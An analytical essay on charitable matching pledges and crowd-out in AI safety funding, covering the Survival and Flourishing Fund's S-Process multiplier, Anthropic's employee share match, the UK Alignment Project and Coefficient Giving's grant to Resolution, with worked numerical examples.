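In each grant round, evaluators called recommenders estimate how much good another dollar would do at each applicant. A procedure called the S-Process turns their estimates into recommended grants. Applicants can ask for part of the money as a matching pledge. Under the rules in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, they choose:

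1. The rate, from 0.25x to 4x. At 0.25x Tallinn adds 25 cents to each outside dollar, and at 4x Tallinn adds $4.
2. The standard grant they want before any of the money becomes conditional.
3. A target for outside donations. The target multiplied by the rate is the cap on the pledge.
4. A deadline, which can fall between the end of the current year and the following September.

In the fund's example, a Beta Institute asks for a standard grant of $35,000, a matching rate of 2x and a target of $50,000. Its pledge can't exceed $100,000.

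| Total recommended | Standard grant | Matching pledge |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $20,000 | none |
| $100,000 | $35,000 | $65,000 |
| $250,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 |

In the middle row, the institute has to raise $32,500 to collect the whole $65,000. If it raises less, Tallinn still matches that amount, provided the match for the quarter is at least $10,000. The pledges aren't legally binding.

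The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommended $34.33 million in total, of which $9.71 million (28 per cent) was in pledges. Speculation grants, which the fund awards quickly before a round ends, made up $0.88 million of the pledges. The other $8.83 million went to 29 organisations, not all of which do safety research (one trains journalists who cover AI).

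| Rate chosen | Organisations | Pledged | Outside gifts needed to claim it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25x | 4 | $2.27 million | $9.09 million |
| 1x | 22 | $5.78 million | $5.78 million |
| 0.75x, 1.5x or 3x | 3 | $0.78 million | $0.57 million |
| Total | 29 | $8.83 million | $15.44 million |

The pledges provide for up to $8.83 million from Tallinn and up to $15.44 million from other people, with four organisations accounting for most of the outside money. The last deadline passed on 30 September 2026, but the announcement doesn't show how much the organisations claimed. The pledges continue in the 2026 round, for which the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned $20 million to $40 million in grants, with the main recommendations due in September.

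### The leverage multiplier

An applicant would normally prefer money without conditions. The fund makes pledges attractive by giving applicants who accept them more weight in the S-Process:

1. The algorithm works out what each organisation would get if there were no matching.
2. It values that money using the recommenders' estimates.
3. It values the money again with the outside donations included, allowing for the rate, the standard grant and the share of the pledge that the organisation will probably claim.
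4. It divides the second value by the first. The result is the leverage multiplier.
5. It multiplies the recommenders' estimates for that organisation by the multiplier, then calculates everyone's grants again.

Suppose an organisation takes all its money from a funder as a matching pledge and claims all of it, and that each extra dollar does the same amount of good there. If the pledge pays *m* dollars for every outside dollar, each pledged dollar is matched with 1/*m* outside dollars, so the multiplier is 1 + 1/*m*. But if only a share *a* of the outside dollars are new, the true multiplier is 1 + *a*/*m*.

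| Rate | Multiplier if every outside dollar is new | If one outside dollar in five is new |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25x | 5 | 1.8 |
| 1x | 2 | 1.2 |
| 4x | 1.25 | 1.05 |

The error is largest at the lowest matching rate, and it can direct money to the less useful laboratory. Suppose the recommenders think a dollar does half as much good at laboratory X as at laboratory Y. If X asks for a 0.25x pledge and Y asks for a standard grant, a multiplier of 5 makes X's score 2.5 times Y's. If only one in five outside dollars is new, X's score should be 0.9 times Y's, which would rank it below Y.

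Real multipliers are smaller than these, because recommenders value each extra dollar less as an organisation receives more funding, and some pledges go unclaimed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says the adjustment accounts for the outside dollars an organisation needs to claim its match, which suggests that the algorithm counts all of those dollars as new donations.

The share of matched donations that is new may be lower than one in five. In the 2005 letters from the American civil liberties charity, about 13 cents of each dollar that donors gave under the 1:1 match was new, which would make the multiplier 1.13. Those were mostly small donors to a different cause, and nobody seems to have run a similar trial with people who give to AI safety.

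### Gifts that count although the match didn't cause them

To qualify, a gift must reach the organisation after the fund announces the pledge and before the deadline. The donor can be a foundation or a company, can have promised the money before the announcement, and need not have heard of the match. A match can't have caused a gift from somebody who didn't know about it, so the fund's whole payment on such a gift is a windfall.

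Suppose a foundation has promised to give a laboratory $400,000 in January. The laboratory asks Tallinn for a 0.25x pledge with a target of $400,000. When the January money arrives, it collects another $100,000 without having approached any new donors. Because of the promise, the laboratory also gets a higher multiplier, which improves its chance of being recommended. Large, well-connected organisations are the most likely to have such promises and to find a 0.25x pledge easy to claim.

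The timing rule adds a small distortion. Money that arrives before the announcement doesn't count, so a laboratory with a willing donor has a reason to ask the donor to wait.

The fund excludes its own money and anything that comes directly or indirectly from the round's funders. An organisation can also exclude a regular donor if it wants the pledge to bring in new ones, but this is voluntary and makes the pledge harder to claim. Excluding gifts that donors had promised in writing before the announcement would remove the most obvious windfalls, though donors could promise orally instead. A simpler option would be to keep the eligibility rules and have the algorithm count only a fifth of outside gifts, or whatever share the evidence supports.

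Besides raising new money, the fund aims to encourage a wider range of donors, deal with them predictably, defer to them to some extent on how much each organisation should get, and make its grantees more independent. A gift that would have been made without the match can still serve some of these aims. When Tallinn matches such a gift, he is still deferring to another donor's judgement, and the gift is if anything better evidence of that judgement because the donor didn't need an incentive to make it.

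An organisation's independence from Tallinn depends more on the matching rate. The one organisation that chose 3x needs to raise only $90,000 from other donors to claim $270,000. Tallinn would then provide three quarters of the combined sum, compared with a fifth at a rate of 0.25x.

### When is a match illusory?

Besides the question of whether donors' gifts are new, there is an older dispute about whether the matching money itself is new. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has warned donors since 2011 that many matches are illusory because the big donor would have given the money anyway.

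*The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching* (Jeff Kaufman, 2015) gives an extreme case. A charity needs $5 million. A foundation offers to match gifts up to $2.5 million but plans to fill whatever gap remains. If small donors give nothing, the foundation pays $5 million. If they give $1 million, it pays $1 million as a match and $3 million to fill the gap. The charity gets $5 million in both cases, so the small donors have in effect given their $1 million to the foundation.

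Most matches aren't that bad. In December 2013 Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, offered to match up to $5 million in gifts to GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households. Ben Kuhn asked people how much more GiveDirectly would get if they gave $10. He thought the right answer was $20, because GiveWell believed that Good Ventures would give more to GiveWell's top charities that year if donors used up the match.

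Kaufman thinks this goes too far. GiveDirectly does get $20, but if the donor had kept the $10, Good Ventures would have kept its $10 too and later spent it on something it considered about as good. The donor's $10 has therefore done roughly $10 worth of good overall.

A little algebra makes the disagreement clearer. Let *v* be the good that the matcher's dollar would have done elsewhere, in the donor's opinion, compared with a dollar at the charity. A matched dollar from the donor then does as much good as

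1 + *m*(1 − *v*)

unmatched dollars.

| What the matcher does with an unclaimed dollar | Value of giving $1 under a 1:1 match |
|---|---|
| Gives it to the same charity anyway | $1.00 |
| Spends it on something the donor rates equally | $1.00 |
| Spends it on something the donor rates half as highly | $1.50 |
| Spends it on something the donor thinks useless | $2.00 |

(The first row assumes that the matcher would have given the charity a fixed sum. If it tops the charity up to a target, as in Kaufman's extreme case, the donor's dollar is worth only *v*.)

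Kaufman accepts that donors whose values differ from the matcher's therefore have good reason to take up the offer. Someone who cares much more about people alive now than about future generations, for example, gains by getting Good Ventures to spend today. Kaufman's rule of thumb is to take a match seriously only if it covers gifts to any charity, as many employers' schemes do, because the matching money would otherwise go to something the donor has no particular interest in.

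By this test, Tallinn's pledges add little to a donation from someone who broadly agrees with the recommenders, since Tallinn would probably spend unclaimed money on similar organisations. They add most for a donor who thinks one organisation on the list is excellent and the rest are ineffective. Some unclaimed money might leave AI safety for the 2026 programme's smaller rounds on climate change and animal welfare, but those rounds have their own budgets.

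A large gift can reassure other donors whether or not it is offered as a match. Defenders of matching also cite this effect, known as social proof, as a reason to match. Kaufman suggests giving the money outright and challenging others to do the same. In the Munich opera trial, an announced gift raised more from donors than the same money offered as a match.

The funder's intentions affect whether the pledge was honest, but not how much the match adds. A funder who makes up the shortfall out of kindness after a disappointing campaign has misled nobody. But donors who have seen this happen will reasonably expect it the next time.

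### Should the funder destroy what donors leave unclaimed?

A funder could make a match completely genuine by promising to destroy any matching money that donors don't claim. The value *v* would then be zero, and every donor could be sure that each dollar they gave brought in another.

Suppose a funder has $100,000 for a laboratory that would get $60,000 from other donors regardless. The table compares a plain grant with two kinds of 1:1 match, assuming that suspicious donors respond less and that the funder's next-best project does 90 per cent as much good per dollar.

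| | Donors give | Laboratory receives | Left over | Total good, in laboratory dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grant | $60,000 | $160,000 | none | $160,000 |
| Match, unclaimed money goes elsewhere | $70,000 | $140,000 | $30,000 | $167,000 |
| Match, unclaimed money burned | $80,000 | $160,000 | $20,000 destroyed | $160,000 |

The threat doubles the new giving, from $10,000 to $20,000, but still does worse than the ordinary match. It would do better only if it brought donors' gifts to more than $83,500.

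Burning money is less wasteful for society than it looks, because it destroys no laboratories or researchers and makes everybody else's dollars worth very slightly more. But a foundation that burns its money still loses the full amount.

A promise to destroy unclaimed matching money is also hard to believe, because the funder has good reason to change its mind once the deadline has passed. To make the promise credible, the funder would have to give the money to somebody else beforehand with instructions to destroy it. A milder option would be to send unclaimed money to a decent charity outside the field. A donor who cares mainly about AI safety would still have a strong reason to give, and the money would do some good if the campaign failed.

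### Open Philanthropy's two-for-one match

In August 2023 Open Philanthropy, the large funder now called Coefficient Giving, offered $2 for every dollar that others gave to the Long-Term Future Fund, up to $3.5 million over six months. The fund makes small grants, many to people who work on AI safety. It had depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, and both wanted it to be more independent.

Donors had to give $1.75 million to claim the whole match, and Open Philanthropy would still have provided two thirds of the resulting $5.25 million. That seems poorly suited to making a fund independent, though it may be a sensible way to withdraw support gradually. A 1:1 match with the same ceiling would have required $3.5 million from donors and cut Open Philanthropy's share to half. The 2005 letters also give little reason to think that donors respond more to a 2:1 match than to a 1:1 match.

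For each dollar a donor gave, the Long-Term Future Fund received $3: the donor's dollar and $2 from Open Philanthropy. The match's value to the donor again depends on *v*. Open Philanthropy was already a leading funder of AI safety, so much of any unclaimed matching money would presumably have gone to other safety work. If a donor thought that work was 80 per cent as good as the fund's, a donated dollar did $1.40 worth of good. If the donor thought the fund's small grants to unknown researchers were twice as useful as Open Philanthropy's usual grants, it did $2 worth.

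Open Philanthropy might have rescued the fund if the campaign had failed, but the stated wish for distance between them makes this less likely, because a rescue would have defeated that purpose.

### Anthropic's match for its employees

When an Anthropic employee gives vested shares to charity, the company also gives shares. Early job advertisements offered three shares for each one given, on up to half of an employee's equity, while later ones offered one for one, on up to a quarter. The plan, quoted in Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*, applies the one-for-one rate to people whose offer letters date from 17 May 2024 or later. Employees who joined earlier keep the better terms.

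The company pays in Class N shares, which have no voting rights. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they otherwise have the same rights as ordinary shares and generally convert into them when the holder sells to an outsider. A charity therefore loses little by receiving them instead of ordinary shares.

Protos reports that Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense for matching the shares that employees donated in August 2026 alone, and settled it in October with about 28 million shares. The employees themselves gave between $0.7 billion and $2 billion, depending on how many of them had 3:1 matching terms.

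Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch's estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the company will add about $53 billion. The company would then add an average of $2.30 per dollar pledged, which implies that roughly two thirds of the pledged money qualifies for the 3:1 rate.

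Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 did not end the match, but it changed some of the conditions around it:

- Gifts now have a market price. Before the flotation the board decided what a share was worth, and its figure for the end of September works out at about $71. The shares went on sale at $83. Since the company owes a number of shares and not a sum of money, every $10 on the price adds about $5.5 billion to the reserved match.
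- Charities can sell the shares on an exchange instead of waiting for a private buyer.
- Donors who give to their own private foundations can generally deduct the market value of listed shares. For unlisted shares, they can usually deduct only what they paid.

Most of the giving still has to wait because many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, published by KSL.

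The match resembles the burning scheme, except that nothing is destroyed. Any shares Anthropic doesn't give to charity stay unissued, so everyone else's shares are worth slightly more. Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* therefore treats the match as a cost to investors. The match also passes Kaufman's test, because employees choose which charities receive it.

Some of those investors would have given the money away themselves. The seven founders have pledged 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, and the company has put 5 per cent of its stock into a public benefit fund. Together these are about an eighth of the company, which is valued at $1.5 trillion. If the founders keep their pledges, about 12 cents of each matching dollar was already meant for charity and the other 88 cents is new.

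### Adding the tax relief

Donors can get tax relief on top of the match. If an employee in the top federal bracket has held shares for more than a year and paid almost nothing for them, selling $100 of the shares would leave $76.20 after the 20 per cent tax on long-term gains and the 3.8 per cent tax on investment income. Giving the shares away avoids these taxes and earns a deduction worth 35 cents per dollar, so the gift costs the employee $76.20 − $35 = $41.20.

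The table shows how the match changes the price of giving.

| What the employee gives | No match | 1:1 match | 3:1 match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash, no deduction | $1.00 | 50¢ | 25¢ |
| Cash, with the deduction | 65¢ | 33¢ | 16¢ |
| Shares that cost almost nothing, with the deduction | 41¢ | 21¢ | 10¢ |

(Anthropic matches only shares, so the cash rows are there for comparison with other matches.)

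With the 3:1 match, the charity gets $400. The employee bears $41 of that, the treasury $59 and Anthropic's shareholders $300. California taxes gains as ordinary income, at up to 13.3 per cent, so an employee there could give up as little as $28, before any state deduction.

Several things raise the price again. The government taxes many employees' shares as salary when they vest, so a later gift saves gains tax only on any rise since then. If the shares haven't risen, the middle row applies. Donors generally can't deduct gifts of appreciated shares to public charities worth more than 30 per cent of their income in one year, though they can carry the rest forward for up to five years. The new floor on deductions also slightly reduces the saving. Employees who would otherwise have kept their shares for life save less too, because American law cancels the taxable gain at death.

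An employee could in principle have the $400 matched again, because Tallinn's pledges accept gifts from almost any outside source. If the employee directed it to an organisation with an unclaimed 1x pledge, the organisation would receive $800, and the price of giving would fall to about 5 cents per dollar received. Tallinn could then report that the pledge had drawn in $400, and Anthropic could report that its match had drawn in the employee's $100, even though neither match drew in that $100 if the employee had always meant to give the shares.

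### Would the employees have given anyway?

Many of the Anthropic employees who take part in the company's match would probably have given without it. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reports that about half of employees take part, a very high rate for giving on this scale. The company has attracted people who were already committed to giving, and some may have chosen it over a rival partly because of the match. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement whose members often pledge a share of their income for life.

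A price of 10 cents is so low that some employees probably gave more because of it. An employee who had planned to give away a tenth of their shares could easily have pledged half, the most that the older terms would match. Anyone who had already planned to give more than half would have received the match but had no added reason to increase their donation, because shares beyond half were not matched.

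The change in matching terms might separate these people, although participation rates can't. Somebody who received an offer letter in early May 2024 gets three matching shares for each one given, while somebody hired a few weeks later gets one. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, so Anthropic, which has the data, could compare their pledges in something close to an experiment with billions of dollars at stake. The comparison would be less reliable if the cap changed at the same time, and recruits who knew about the change might have hurried to sign.

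Even if every employee would have given the same shares without a match, the company's $53 billion would still be mostly new to charity, because shareholders would otherwise have kept it. Tallinn's matching money, by contrast, was probably going to similar charities already, so his pledges add only the extra money that other donors give in response.

Money in a charity's account may also take years to reach a researcher. Some employees give to donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that let a donor take the tax deduction immediately and choose the final recipients later. Anthropic's match counts as paid when the shares arrive in such an account.

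### When the donors outnumber the projects

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe arrived at a similar figure of at least $37 billion, according to KSL. Both figures cover giving to all causes and describe what donors intend to give. Anthropic's filing, for example, describes its founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" (quoted in Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*).

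Even a small part of the $76 billion in employee pledges and matches would greatly increase funding for AI safety. One per cent would be $760 million, about 22 times the total recommended in Tallinn's 2025 round. The field is already short of experienced researchers to fund.

Matching makes less sense in these conditions because matches are meant to persuade reluctant people to give, and an engineer with $10 million in a donor-advised fund has already given that money. That donor needs help finding good projects. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone built a new platform for such donors, argues that applicants have a strong incentive to oversell themselves and that many of the best grants are small.

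The platform, Lightcone Commons, has funders share costs instead of matching one another. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz explains that each funder states how much they value additional money at each organisation. The funders then take turns giving to the remaining opportunity they value most. Suppose two funders would each be willing to cover a laboratory's whole $200,000 budget. Under a match, each might hold back in the hope that the other will pay more. On the platform, each pays about $100,000 and has another $100,000 for the next project on their list.

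Anyone giving at least $100,000 a year can join. Evaluators receive 2 per cent of the money that follows their advice, and the platform takes 3 per cent. The organisers expected the first round to distribute about $20 million. A funder can still understate their interest in a popular laboratory and leave the others to pay for it, but Mowshowitz thinks the others would notice.

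## Do government grants for AI safety research displace other funding?

Funders on Lightcone's platform can see what the others are willing to pay for. They can also see when a government pays for a laboratory's research, and may then give their own money elsewhere. Earlier examples assumed crowd-out of 25 per cent, but estimates for real charities range from zero to 100 per cent.

### Charities that stop asking

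Most early studies of charities found no sign that government grants displaced private donations, but they could easily have missed it, as Payne (2009) explains in *Does Government Funding Change Behavior?* Voters who care about the poor tend both to give to charities and to elect politicians who fund them. A natural disaster can also bring in public and private money at the same time. Grants and donations then rise together, even if each grant discourages some donors.

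Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, tried to isolate the effect of grants on donations using the tax returns of 8,062 American charities from 1985 to 2002, most of them in human services and housing. They used only the changes in grants that they could predict from the seniority of each state's members of Congress, which affects the flow of public money but shouldn't make donors more or less generous. For each dollar of grant, gifts fell by 76 cents with this correction, whereas a simple comparison showed them rising by 2.5 cents.

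Most of that fall came from the charities themselves. For a grant of $1,000, the estimates work out roughly as follows:

1. The charity spends $141 less on fundraising.
2. Each dollar of fundraising had been bringing in more than $5, so the charity loses about $800 in gifts.
3. Donors' direct response to the grant is to give about $40 more.

Gifts fall by about $760 in total. Since the charity also saves $141 on fundraising, it has about $385 more to spend on its work than without the grant. The neutrality theorem, under which donors give less because their taxes already fund the charity, explains none of the fall in gifts. Andreoni and Payne think that managers dislike fundraising and stop once they have enough money. A government could therefore limit the fall by requiring charities to keep up their fundraising after a grant.

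The 76-cent estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 18 cents to $1.34. Seniority in Congress is a fairly weak predictor of grants, and more seniority unexpectedly went with smaller ones. The study also tracks each charity's own income rather than total giving to its cause. If a food bank stops writing to a donor and the donor gives to another food bank instead, the first food bank's income falls even though the cause has not lost a gift.

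Researchers who apply for safety grants seldom ask the public for money, but a government grant could also lead them to seek less funding elsewhere. A professor with three years of government funding has less reason to apply to a foundation. If the professor doesn't apply, the foundation still has its money and the professor has more time for research.

### When a grant attracts other money

Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2014), in *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?*, studied 5,071 applications to a programme that gave National Lottery money to British charities between 2002 and early 2006. Charities that won grants did better than applicants that did not. The typical grant was about £139,000, paid over up to three years.

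Assessors scored each proposal on seven criteria, but committees also considered politics and a limited budget, so some charities won grants with scores at which others were rejected. Andreoni and colleagues compared how winners' and losers' incomes changed after the decision, first for all applicants and then for only those whose scores could have led to either outcome. Winners' total incomes rose by just over 20 per cent relative to losers'.

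The table shows how much a charity's total income rose for each pound of grant. A figure of £1 means no crowd-out.

| | Over three years | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Small charities, all applicants | £0.88 | £1.01 |
| Small charities, close calls at the same meeting | £0.87 | £0.97 |
| Medium charities, all applicants | £0.93 | £1.64 |
| Medium charities, close calls at the same meeting | £0.48 | £1.11 |

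(Small charities had incomes of £10,000 to £100,000 a year, and medium ones up to £1 million.)

Grants to small charities displaced little or none of their other income. Among medium-sized charities whose applications were close calls, about half of the grant seemed to have displaced other income after three years, but not after five, so an early evaluation would have been more pessimistic. The £1.64 figure is weak evidence that grants brought in other money. For charities with incomes above £1 million, the grants were too small a part of their budgets to show a clear effect.

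One likely reason for the better result is that most of the lottery money went to new and separate projects, for which the charities might not have looked for money elsewhere. A grant can also act as seed money. Suppose a project needs £500,000 before it can start. A donor with £50,000 has little reason to give first, but if a grant covers £450,000, the same gift lets the project start.

Like an announced lead gift, a grant can also signal quality. Andreoni and Payne (2013) found signs of this among more than 13,000 Canadian charities. Total crowd-out was at least 83 cents per grant dollar, again mostly because charities cut back on fundraising. But with fundraising held constant, individuals gave more to charities that won grants, while foundations and other charities gave less. This drop in institutional giving made up about a third of the total crowd-out.

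Andreoni and Payne's explanation is that individuals know little about a charity and learn something from the government's choice. Foundations already know the charity well, so the grant mainly tells them that it needs their money less. (The split between donors is less certain than the total, because the Canadian data don't show how much fundraising went on each kind of donor.)

The largest private funders of AI safety research employ people to judge technical proposals, so they resemble the Canadian foundations more than the Canadian public.

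### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most powerful AI models, launched a fund called the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025. The fund pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. It started with over £15 million. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, new partners brought the total to £27 million in February 2026. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that.

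The other companies in the coalition are Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia contribute money, and the remaining partners are mostly philanthropic funders and investors, such as Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures.

More than 800 applications arrived from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average grant of roughly £450,000. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for an AI system designed to avoid hidden agendas. Another went to a group of economists, including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who want to apply the theory of incentives to the control of AI.

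The British government promised a second round of grants for the summer of 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a press release from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. The AI Security Institute has since closed applications and thinks it unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though in *The Alignment Project* it promises other academic grants. In October the government announced another £120 million for the institute itself, but The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* mentions no new round of grants.

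### A pool without a price

The Alignment Project has no published matching formula, so giving the researchers another pound still costs a partner a pound. Estimates of how donors respond to changes in the price of giving therefore can't show how much of the £27 million is new.

The government also risks less than it would with a matching grant. If OpenAI had always meant to spend £5.6 million on outside alignment research, it received no windfall, because the government paid it nothing. But in that case the government can't credit its fund with the £5.6 million. Whether each partner's money is additional depends on what that partner would have done without the fund.

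| What would have happened without the pool | Extra money for safety research from OpenAI's £5.6 million |
|---|---|
| OpenAI spends it on products | £5.6 million |
| OpenAI gives it to other outside safety researchers | None |
| OpenAI spends it on its own safety team | None |
| The British government pays for the same projects | None, unless the government spends what it saved on other safety research |

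OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the grant as funding additional projects that the institute had already vetted, with OpenAI having no influence over the selection. At the average grant size, £5.6 million would fund about 12 projects. The paper's claim about the projects is reasonable, but it doesn't establish which row of the table applies to the money.

Partners benefit from joining. If a funder normally spends 10 pence on evaluation for every pound it grants, using the institute's reviewers cuts the cost of a £1 grant from £1.10 to £1, a discount of about 9 per cent. A company may value the good publicity more than this saving. Partners could also have struck private bargains in which one paid only because another did, which would amount to an unpublished match.

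### Do companies cut their own research?

A company that gives to the pool could take the money from its own safety team. OpenAI says it will continue its internal work but gives no budget figures. It previously provided far less computing power for safety than it had promised.

In-house and outside safety research differ enough that a company has little technical reason to trade one for the other. OpenAI keeps in-house the work that needs its newest models and a lot of computing power, and expects outsiders to do better at theory and at ideas that don't fit any company's plans. A mathematician's work on the theory of learning doesn't replace an engineer's tests of the next model. A company may still cut one to pay for the other if its finance director sees safety as a single budget line, or if it funds safety mainly to look responsible. There is no direct evidence either way.

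### Do foundations withdraw?

The best evidence that foundations withdraw comes from the Canadian charities. Foundations show no sign of a general retreat from AI safety. Open Philanthropy published *A Call for AI Safety Research* in 2025, the year the Alignment Project began. It is now called Coefficient Giving and has expanded quickly. Most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made to reduce catastrophic risks date from 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

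But a foundation can give more overall and still drop the projects that a government takes on. Suppose a foundation had set aside £400,000 for a project that now has state funding. If it moves the money to another safety project that it considers 90 per cent as good, the field still gains £400,000, worth about as much as £360,000 spent on the original project. If it moves the money to biosecurity, which Coefficient Giving also funds, safety research gains nothing. The original project's accounts would show complete crowd-out in both cases.

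The risk of displacing other funding varies among the Alignment Project's grants. A safety non-profit such as LawZero is an obvious candidate for a grant from any foundation in the field. Foundations probably weren't considering economists who had never worked on AI, and the AI Security Institute asks for researchers from fields that may never have considered alignment in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025).

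The pool could also displace direct grants from its philanthropic partners. Schmidt Sciences might have given its share to alignment researchers anyway. If so, the pool changed who chose the projects and saved Schmidt Sciences the work of selecting them.

### Do the same researchers just change employer?

Even if a grant displaces no other funding, it may add less research than it pays for. Suppose a new institute hires 50 researchers, of whom 40 leave safety jobs at universities and charities. If their old employers can't replace them, the field gains only 10 people, although the funder pays for 50. The other 40 may do better work with more computing power and better colleagues, but that is a smaller gain than 40 new researchers would bring. Part of the money can also go to higher pay instead of more research.

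Nobody seems to have counted these moves for AI safety, but there is at least one prominent case. Geoffrey Irving, the AI Security Institute's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began, now leads Resolution, a non-profit that does alignment research with money from Coefficient Giving. A single move doesn't show that the total amount of research stayed the same, since the institute can hire somebody else.

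The Alignment Project probably causes less displacement than a fund that pays only established safety researchers. When a cognitive scientist takes up alignment, AI safety gains a researcher, although some other part of cognitive science loses one. The size of the gain depends on how much additional time goes into alignment research. A professor who relabels an existing line of work as "AI alignment" contributes much less than one who hires two postdocs to start a new project.

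### The companies' own fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a similar pool in October 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the pool at over $10 million, with contributions from the four companies, Jaan Tallinn and three foundations, including Schmidt Sciences. The Alignment Project is more than three times as large at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its grant.

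The AI Safety Fund pays for independent research, including standardised tests of what the most advanced models can do. Companies need such tests themselves, so the fund is more likely than the Alignment Project to pay for work they would have commissioned anyway. But a test designed by an outsider is worth more to the public than one a company designs for its own model.

The fund has distributed two rounds of grants and will spend the remaining money on narrow, urgent problems. Its first administrator, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the companies' forum took over. The forum's control makes the fund less independent than one run by a government, though governments have their own interests in what gets tested.

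Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences back both the Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund. If they joined the Alignment Project instead of giving more to the AI Safety Fund, part of the £27 million is not additional funding. Their records would show whether they had planned another contribution to the AI Safety Fund.

### A condition on hiring instead of a match

In July 2026 Resolution, which had started the month before, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Alexander Berger, the foundation's head, called it the foundation's largest grant for technical AI safety (Pirate Wires, *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment*, 2026). The grant is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project.

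Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the money into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. If the $52 million had instead been a 1:1 match, Resolution would have had to raise the same amount elsewhere. Raising it would have shown that donors liked the idea, but not that Resolution could find people to hire.

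The actual condition works the other way round. If Resolution can't find enough good people and doesn't need the computing power, Coefficient Giving can spend the $52 million on something else instead of leaving it in Resolution's account. But the condition gives no other donor a reason to contribute, because it doesn't change what their dollar brings in. (The AI Security Institute guards against idle money in a simpler way in its smaller Challenge Fund, by normally paying monthly in arrears as projects reach their milestones.)

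Under a hiring condition, a researcher who leaves a university safety group counts as much as one who has never worked on safety, unless the contract says otherwise. Resolution says it pays well above what non-profits and universities usually do, though it won't match the shares that AI companies offer. It could therefore meet its targets partly by drawing researchers away from other safety groups. Coefficient Giving could reduce this by giving less weight to people who already work in the field, but that might mean losing the most qualified candidates.

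Resolution is new, so it had no regular donors for the grant to displace. Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now, but Resolution plans to raise larger sums from several sources once it has results. If it behaves like the American charities, it will put less effort into fundraising until then. Resolution will also pass some of the grant on to outside researchers, so part of the $160 million could support work that other funders leave unfunded.

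### Are there enough researchers and evaluators?

More money buys more research only if there are researchers to do the work and people to decide which projects to fund. By early 2025 Open Philanthropy was short of both. Peter Favaloro, one of its grantmakers, wrote in a forum comment that a lack of technical staff to evaluate proposals had held back its safety grants. When the foundation looked for projects it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready to start.

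The Alignment Project's 800 applications may overstate the unmet need for funding, because many researchers will apply for any grant of up to £1 million. About one in eight applications reached the shortlist, and the timetable gave the institute one week for the first assessment. About 60 per cent of those shortlisted got money. OpenAI said its grant allowed more vetted projects to go ahead, which suggests that the round was short of money rather than good proposals. It is harder to say whether another £27 million would have funded projects as good.

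Shared evaluation eases the shortage of reviewers, because when 15 funders rely on the same panel, each application needs one assessment instead of several. But that panel's mistakes then affect all the funders' money, and a good idea it dislikes has fewer other sources of funding.

Coefficient Giving now encourages the organisations it funds to spend more on computing and salaries. Higher salaries can bring people into the field, although at first they may mostly move existing researchers between organisations. Spending on computing may increase research sooner. Resolution thinks AI systems are now good enough to make real progress on the theory of alignment, and plans to spend heavily on them. If that works, a funder can buy more research without waiting for universities to train more researchers, though someone will still have to judge which results are right.

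### How to measure displacement

The AI Security Institute already has most of what it would need for a study like that of the lottery grants. It could follow the 60 projects it funded and the 41 it shortlisted but turned down, focusing mainly on those with similar scores. The applicants it rejected at the first stage would be a less useful comparison because many of their proposals were probably weaker.

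Suppose that three years later, the funded projects have received an average of £450,000 from the institute and £100,000 from others, while similar projects without a grant have received £250,000 from others. The grants would have displaced £150,000 per project, or 33 pence for each pound granted.

With so few projects, that figure would be very uncertain. If other funding typically varied by about £400,000 from one project to the next, the margin of error would be about £160,000, and the true displacement could be anywhere from zero to 69 pence per pound. Several rounds would narrow that range, so not running the second one has another disadvantage.

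Comparing winners with rejected applicants can also overstate crowd-out by counting money that moved between projects as money lost. A foundation with £150,000 to spend might give it to a rejected project because the winner no longer needs it. The gap in private funding between the two would then look like crowd-out, although the field had lost nothing. To detect this, an evaluator would need the foundation's dated records of the grants it was considering and of where the money went after the government's decision.

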